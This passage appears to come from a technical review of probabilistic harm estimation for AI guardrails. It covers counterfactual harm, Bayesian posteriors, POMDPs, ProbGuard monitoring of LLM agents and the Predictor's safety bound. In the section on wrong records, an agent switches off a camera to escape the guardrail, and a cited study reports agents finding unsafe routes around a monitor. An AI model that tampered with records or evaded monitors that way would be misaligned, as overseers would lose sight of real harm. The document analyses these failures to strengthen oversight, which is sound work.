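Adding memory doesn't solve this problem. A state that included the fact "would have recovered untreated" could be labeled correctly, but no history contains that fact, because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated. The data show only how often patients die under each choice. If 50% die untreated and 20% die treated, the share of patients who die from treatment but would have lived without it could be anything from 0 to 20%. Two theories can have the same transition probabilities but different values for this share, so the data leave their odds at the prior value. The odds also stayed at the prior value for the untried jump, but one jump could have settled that question, whereas data from more patients would not settle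 this one.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* computes bounds on counterfactual probabilities. It treats each transition as the fixed result of the state, the action and a hidden random factor. Many of these structural causal models produce the same transition table, so the bounds cover all of them, for every table within the learned intervals. To keep the bounds narrow, the method assumes, among other things, that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual. Without such assumptions, the bounds often run from 0 to 1.

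A designer might instead label a death after Treatment 2 as worse than a death after Treatment 1, but this works only until the environment changes. Suppose a new strain of the disease swaps the two mechanisms, so that Treatment 1 now kills 20% of patients and Treatment 2 does nothing when it fails. Both survival rates stay at 80%, so the labels still rank Treatment 1 higher, even though it is now the harmful one.

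Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this for any objective that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. Under mild conditions, the environment can change so that an agent maximising the objective will choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it is retrained in the new environment. An action is needlessly harmful if another would be less harmful and at least as good for the person on average. The theorem covers agents that maximise an objective, not guardrails, but labels on transitions have the same limitation.

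Their own remedy is to multiply the expected harm by a weight and subtract it from the expected benefit. In a model of dosing for the drug aripiprazole, a weight of 100 lowers the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduces expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

### Disputes about the comparison

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, agree that Treatment 2 is more harmful, but calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. In their account, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below a default level of well-being and another available action would have led to a better one. They set the default at being cured. Treatment 2 then harms everyone it kills, including patients whom the disease would have killed later. Treatment 1 fails in 20% of patients, and Treatment 2 would have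 cured 80% of those, so Treatment 1 harms 16% of all patients.

One objection to measuring harm against a default action is that if the default is "no treatment", a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. This is a serious problem for a guardrail, which could then count as harmless by blocking every action.

An earlier paper by Beckers and colleagues gives an example in which comparing outcomes fails to identify harm. A military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have been no better off without the bombing, but it seems clear that the bombing harmed them. To count it as harm, Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that can hold some facts of the actual case fixed while varying the action. Richens and colleagues have a separate, path-dependent measure for complicated cases.

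A state can sometimes contain everything the comparison needs. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, the customary tip for a meal is $20 and Alice has only $5 in cash. She doesn't harm the waiter by leaving all of it, but by the same definition, a $5 tip would harm the waiter if she had $30. A state that includes the contents of her wallet distinguishes the two cases. This works because what Alice could have done is visible, unlike what would have happened to an untreated patient.

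Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition counts some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute for anything but simple models. Beckers and colleagues prove that the computation is intractable in the worst case, but expect most practical cases to have few enough variables to make it feasible.

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) criticise the counterfactual approach for a different reason. They rank the outcomes of tuberculosis from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects) and compare three hypothetical choices.

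| Choice | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 6 for a sixth, 3 for the rest |

Switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics makes at most half of patients worse off, and so does switching from strong to weak antibiotics. But switching directly from no treatment to weak antibiotics makes at least two thirds worse off. A guardrail that approves any change that helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore approve both steps and end with weak antibiotics, even though it would have rejected the direct switch.

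Sawant and Stensrud prefer "interventionist" harm, which is a drop in average utility compared with the standard treatment. It requires only the probability of each outcome under each choice, and for a given utility function it always ranks the choices consistently. But the ranking depends heavily on that function. If each outcome's utility equals its rank, all three choices average 3.5. Other utilities that keep the outcomes in the same order can put any of the three first.

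For a guardrail that learns transition probabilities, interventionist harm is the most practical of these definitions, because everything it requires except the utilities can be estimated from the data. A guardrail using this definition would allow both treatments in the example from Richens and colleagues, since each lowers the risk of death from 50% to 20%. The Predictor in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' 2026 paper makes a similar comparison with abstaining. However, interventionist harm can't distinguish Treatment 1 from Treatment 2.

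Other researchers have kept the counterfactual definition of harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers software that helps experts make predictions. The software causes harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with its help. The method looks for settings that keep the average harm below a limit the user chooses, much as a guardrail does with C. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also defines harm relative to a baseline decision, but evaluates it under an AI system's own model of the world.

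### Harm in the data and harm judged afterwards

Bengio and colleagues allow for two sources of labels. The harm may be an observed part of the state, so the record shows whether it occurred. Or a fixed rule or a language model may label the states afterwards, in which case the labels aren't part of the data.

Only observed harm changes the posterior. Suppose some climbers come back to Start injured. One theory gives an injury rate of 2% per safe crossing and another gives 20%. If the record notes injuries, Start splits into two states, "Start, hurt" and "Start, unhurt". Three injuries in ten safe crossings then multiply the odds of the 20% theory by

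(0.20 ÷ 0.02)³ × (0.80 ÷ 0.98)⁷ ≈ 242

If the record doesn't note injuries, all ten transitions are recorded as (Ledge, cross, Start). These are equally probable under both theories, so the odds between the theories don't change. A language model might label Start with a harm probability of 0.02, and that label would stay the same however many climbers came back injured.

A fall is different because Fall is a visible state. Each fall changes the belief about p whether or not anyone has labelled Fall as harmful.

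Judging harm afterwards means nobody has to get hurt before a label exists, but data can't correct a bad label. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the posterior include uncertainty about what the safety specification means. Suppose a crossing leads to Fall with probability 0.10 and to Stranded with probability 0.05, and it is unclear whether being stranded is a harm. The harm probability is 0.10 if it isn't and 0.15 if it is. If each reading of the specification is part of a theory, a guardrail that takes the worst plausible case uses 0.15. Labels now differ between theories, which gives up part of the independence assumption. Finding out which reading is right would still require evidence about what people meant, which transitions can't provide.

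### When the record is wrong

Observed labels have their own weakness because the data contain only what was recorded. Bengio and colleagues split the next state into a harm record and everything else. The label normally follows the record, but in some hard-to-reach states the record can show no harm when harm has occurred. An agent trying to get past the guardrail has an incentive to seek out those states.

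In the ledge world, suppose a camera records every crossing, and an agent guiding climbers can switch it off. Under the "actual harm" theory, H = 1 when a climber falls. Under the "recorded harm" theory, H = 1 when the record shows a fall. As with the pair in the previous section, the odds between the two theories don't change while the recording works, because both predict the same observations.

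Suppose the probability of harm from crossing with the camera off is 0.5 under the actual-harm theory and 0.01 under the recorded-harm theory, where it isn't zero because someone else might report the fall. If the actual-harm theory has a prior of 0.01, the posterior average is about 0.015 and the product rule gives 0.01, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 allows the crossing under either estimate. A 95% guarantee for the plausible set requires α to be below 0.0005. With α = 0.0004, the set contains both theories, so the estimate is 0.5 and the guardrail blocks the crossing.

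Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail block the first act of tampering. It can do this only if the actual-harm theory also counts tampering itself as harmful. This matters if switching off the camera is a separate step, because nobody falls during that step and a one-step check would otherwise allow it.

Preventing the first failure is essential because the data become misleading afterwards. Each unfilmed crossing recorded as safe multiplies the odds of the recorded-harm theory by 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. After five such crossings, the actual-harm theory drops out of the plausible set and the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.01, even if all five climbers died. The theorem about the true theory doesn't prevent this, because the recorded-harm theory is now the one that correctly describes the data. A guardrail also can't block a failure that no action causes, such as a flat battery.

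A theory that described both the camera and the ledge would be more robust. It would predict a safe record whenever the camera is off, so those records wouldn't count against it, and it would still give the crossing a harm probability of 0.5. But under that theory, the learner can't see whether the climber fell, so the world is no longer fully observed.

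## Does the method extend to hidden states and very large worlds?

A switched-off camera hides the outcome of a crossing, but hidden facts can also change the risk of the next crossing. Suppose the ledge is either sound or cracked, and nobody can see which. A climber has a 1% chance of dying on a sound ledge and a 50% chance on a cracked one. The ledge starts out sound, and each crossing has a 10% chance of cracking it.

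Every climber sees the same thing, Ledge, but the risk rises as long as the crossings stay safe.

| Crossing | Probability that the ledge is already cracked | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.148 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 0.172 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.186 | 0.101 |

The harm probability levels off at about 0.11. A transition table can't reproduce this because it uses the same p for every crossing. Adding the wear to the state would fix the table, but nobody can measure the wear here.

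### Theories about whole histories

The general version of the framework from Bengio and colleagues doesn't need a visible state. A theory gives a probability for each observation given all the earlier ones, and the probability of a record is the product:

P(z₁, …, zₜ | τ) = P(z₁ | τ) × P(z₂ | z₁, τ) × … × P(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, τ)

Bayes' rule then works as before. Under the cracking-ledge theory, four safe crossings followed by a fall have a probability of 0.078. A fall followed by four safe crossings has a probability of only 0.007, because the first climber crosses a ledge that is certainly sound. Under theory B, with p fixed at 0.10, both records have a probability of 0.066. A late fall therefore favours the cracking theory over B by 1.2 to 1, and an early fall favours B by about 9 to 1. Both records have the same transition counts, so a learner that keeps only counts cannot use this evidence.

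The plausible-set bound still holds when the harm probability also depends on the history. The main difficulty is writing down the theories, because each one must include a probability for what follows every possible history. Twenty crossings, each safe or fatal, have about a million possible histories.

### Belief over hidden states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) supplies a compact rule for all those histories. It keeps the Markov assumption but applies it to a state that the agent can't see. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) sets out the usual form, which adds an observation model to the transition model. The observation model gives the probability of each observation o after action a leads to state s'. The agent holds a belief b, a probability for each hidden state, and updates it after every step:

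b'(s') ∝ P(o | s', a, τ) × [sum over s of P(s' | s, a, τ) × b(s)]

On the ledge, the hidden state combines the climber's position with the condition of the rock, and the observation reveals only the position. The middle column of the table above shows the belief about the rock's condition. The harm probability is the average of the hidden states' risks, weighted by this belief, so for the third crossing it is 0.852 × 0.01 + 0.148 × 0.50 = 0.082.

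The belief assigns probabilities to the possible states of the rock, assuming one theory is right, while the posterior assigns probabilities to the theories themselves. A fully specified POMDP is a single theory in the general sense, because summing over the hidden paths gives a probability for every history. The general version is broader because a theory may produce those probabilities by any rule. But a POMDP can represent harm that nobody observes, such as an injury that a climber conceals, by including it in the hidden state.

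Learning the probabilities is harder when states are hidden. When states are visible, each transition adds one to a count. But after safely crossing a ledge that may be cracked, the learner doesn't know which count to raise. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) describes a standard answer: treat the counts as part of the hidden state. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues define the resulting Bayes-adaptive POMDP, with Dirichlet beliefs about both the transition and the observation probabilities. The learner then has to weigh every path the hidden state might have taken. With two hidden conditions that can switch at any step, ten steps allow 1,024 paths.

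Planning is harder still, because with an unlimited horizon no algorithm can decide in general whether any policy exists that keeps the probability of harm below a given threshold. A guardrail that evaluates one action over a fixed number of steps avoids this problem.

### Neural networks as theories

Counting also fails when every state is visible but there are too many of them. In Cartpole, a standard test problem, an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the same state practically never recurs, and almost every count would be 0 or 1.

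For such worlds, Hau and Abate train an ensemble of N neural networks, each of which predicts the next state and the reward. The agent treats each network as a theory and starts with a belief of 1/N in it. After every step, the agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying its belief in each network by the probability density that network gave the observed step, then rescaling the beliefs so that they add up to 1. If three equally trusted networks gave the step densities of 2, 1 and 0.5, the new beliefs are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

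On two Cartpole tasks that included avoiding unsafe zones, Hau and Abate's agent reached the maximum score after 180 and 160 training episodes, while an agent without a model took 250 and 220. These results measure learning speed, not how well an ensemble estimates harm, because they tested their one-step harm check only on the slippery grid. In principle, a guardrail could sample next states from each network, find the share that are harmful, and combine the shares by any of the rules in the earlier sections.

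The weak point is the list of theories. A few trained networks will almost never include the true one, so realisability fails and the safety theorems don't apply. For twelve networks with equal priors, a 95% guarantee gives a workable α of about 0.004 only if the true theory is among them and so has a prior of 1/12. A theory missing from the list has a prior of zero. The networks may also share a mistake. If they learned from the same safe data, they can all predict a harmless jump, and then even the worst-case estimate of harm over the whole ensemble is too low. Retraining the networks during use also violates the proof's assumption that the list of theories stays fixed.

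*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how such a belief behaves, using twelve networks and recorded movements of a simulated robot. Updating the belief made predictions more accurate in 10 of 12 tasks, but the network with the highest belief kept changing along the trajectory. If one network were correct, it would normally gain the highest belief and keep it, so it is more likely that different networks were best in different parts of the state space. Overconfident predictions would also make the belief fluctuate more. If a network predicts a bell curve, an outcome five standard deviations from the centre has a density about 270,000 times lower than one at the centre, so a single such outcome can almost eliminate the network that had been most accurate until then.

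### Shrinking the world to a few states

Another option is to reduce the world to few enough states that counting works again. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents driven by language models. A designer chooses a few yes-or-no conditions that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Three conditions give at most eight symbolic states, and the system ignores everything else about the house.

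The system then records runs of the agent, translates them into sequences of symbolic states and counts the transitions. Let n(s, s') be the number of times s' followed s, n(s) the total number of transitions from s, and k(s) the number of next states that the designer considers possible. The estimate is

P(s' | s) = (n(s, s') + 1) ÷ (n(s) + k(s))

and it is zero for impossible transitions, such as reaching the destination after a collision. The added 1 is called Laplace smoothing, and it keeps a possible transition from getting probability zero just because nobody has seen it yet. The result equals the posterior mean under a Dirichlet prior with a count of 1 for each possible next state. Ten safe crossings of the ledge would again give a fall a probability of 1/12.

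PRISM, the model checker, computes the probability that a run from the current symbolic state never reaches an unsafe one. If that probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard intervenes by stopping the agent or adding a warning to its prompt. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter. For rules with deadlines, such as stopping within ten seconds, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state, much as the automaton in the previous section added the dose of gas. If the probabilities are computed in advance, each check of a household agent takes less than 50 milliseconds for models of up to 32 states.

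ProbGuard learns a Markov chain, which has no actions. Its transition probabilities depend on both the agent's habits and the environment, so the behaviour policy no longer cancels. Suppose a crossing is fatal half the time, but the recorded agent crosses on only one visit in ten and otherwise waits. The chain gives a fall from Ledge a probability of 0.05, but a new agent that always crosses would fall with probability 0.5. The chain predicts what will happen if the recorded agent keeps behaving as it did, and can't evaluate one unusual action separately. Wang and colleagues collect all the runs before deployment and don't update the chain afterwards, so a change to the agent's model or instructions can make the estimates wrong.

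The error guarantee is PAC, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one. The number of runs needed depends on how much small errors in single transitions add up over a long run. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household models need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Smoothing makes the requirement impractical for driving, because a car stays in the same symbolic state on more than 99.9% of steps. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate the driving models from plain frequencies, which need 185 to 1,016 runs but give a weaker guarantee and treat unseen transitions as impossible.

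Their experiments used 30 runs per task, so the guarantee does not apply to any of the measured results. An ε of 0.1 would also be too coarse for a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05.

In the household tests, the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. The last column below is a baseline calculated from the other figures. It shows how often the agent would have acted unsafely if the monitor had stopped tasks at random until the completion rate fell to the same level.

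| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe with random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 33.5% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 28.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 13.9% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 32.7% |

Stopping the agent works better than chance, but much of the benefit comes from the agent not finishing the task. Warning the agent is more impressive, since it removes about 65% of the unsafe behaviour and keeps 80% of the completed tasks.

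Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a driving system in a simulator, where it predicted the violation in all seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and the average warning time for each scenario ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation, with three of the seven under a second. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, but at that setting ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

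Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies for *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found runtime monitoring to be the most mature way to enforce safety, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims. In one study they describe, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes.

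The guarantee also depends on the chosen conditions. It compares the learned chain with a true chain over the same symbolic states, and such a chain exists only if those states contain everything that affects what happens next. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice. For example, "ledge" is a poor choice when the rock can crack, because it leaves out the rock's condition. Even with unlimited data, the estimated risk would settle at an average that is too high for the first crossing and too low for the fifth. Reducing a large world to symbolic states can therefore reintroduce hidden states.

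### Statements in place of states

In their 2026 paper on the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues take the opposite approach and try to represent everything that language can describe. The basic variables are true-or-false statements, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". A complete state of the world would specify the truth value of every statement, but the method never lists these states, and most of the truth values remain hidden. Instead, a neural network answers queries of the form "how probable is y, given x?"

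| Part | In the MDP | In the Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| State | visible to the learner | the truth values of all statements, mostly hidden |
| Data | transitions | statements recorded as true |
| Theory | a transition model | a causal model, written as a program |
| Posterior | computed by Bayes' rule | approximated by a neural network |
| Harm | a label on states | a statement, H, chosen by the designers |
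| Context | a state and a proposed action | the situation and an answer that the system might release |

The data need more preparation than transitions do. If a guide writes that the ledge is safe, the system records that the guide wrote it. That the ledge is safe becomes a hidden statement, which is one possible explanation for what the guide wrote. Another is that the guide was careless. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Bengio and colleagues specify what this step has to achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

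A causal model gives every statement an equation that determines its truth from other statements and random noise. Separate variables outside the causal model represent which facts get recorded. This matters if newspapers report falls more often than safe crossings. The prior favours shorter programs. The paper replaces a fixed p with the requirement that future events follow the same mechanisms as past ones.

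At run time, a second component, the Explainer, can propose a few hidden statements relevant to a query. The network gives each statement a probability, and the system averages over them. The network doesn't go through the causal models one by one.

Its guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it. It estimates the probability of H in both cases, converts each probability r to log-odds, ln(r ÷ (1 − r)), and withholds the answer if releasing it raises the log-odds by at least a set margin. With a margin of 0.5, this check can disagree with a fixed threshold of 0.05 in both directions:

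| Harm if withheld | Harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Margin of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.69 | withhold | reject |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.32 | release | reject |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.69 | withhold | allow |

The comparison avoids blaming an answer for danger that exists anyway. But a fixed margin allows a rise of eight percentage points when the risk is already high, and blocks a doubling of a minute risk. The paper raises very small probabilities to a fixed minimum, which would prevent the second problem if the minimum were above two in a million. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which isn't true for a patient who needs treatment. Increases from separate answers can add up too, in which case ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by almost 0.5 would make the odds nearly 150 times as high.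 Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate limit for the whole deployment, but leave open how to derive it from the limit on each answer.

The estimate itself is a posterior average, not the worst case over a plausible set, so a correct warning can again be outvoted.

### A guarantee relative to the posterior

Training might produce a network that systematically hides danger. The main theorem of the 2026 paper bounds the probability of this. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than the limit for the whole deployment. The bound is

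P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot can harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

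The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues offer the number only as an illustration. The number is optimistic, because a single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise manipulation, could cause all 10,000 errors together. The argument for a small C_bad is that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so it doesn't directly push the predictor towards dangerous ones. Neither quantity can be calculated directly in practice.

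The definition of "dangerous" also uses the posterior's estimate of harm rather than the true probability. More computation can bring the network closer to the posterior, but if the posterior misses a hazard, a network that matches it perfectly will miss the hazard too and still count as safe.

The untried jump shows the difference. In the earlier case, the severe theory, which predicts certain death, has a posterior of 0.01, and a perfect predictor gives the jump a harm probability of 0.03. If staying on the ledge carries a risk of 0.02, advising the jump raises the log-odds of harm by 0.41, so a guardrail with a margin of 0.5 allows the advice. If the severe theory is true, a climber who follows the advice dies, even though the theorem still holds.

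The 2024 plausible-set theorem bounds the true harm probability if the true theory is on the list. With α below 0.0005, its guardrail would block this jump, but it would also block it if the mild theory were true. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the Predictor, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the safety argument doesn't by itself cover one-off honest mistakes. Advising the fatal jump would be one such mistake.
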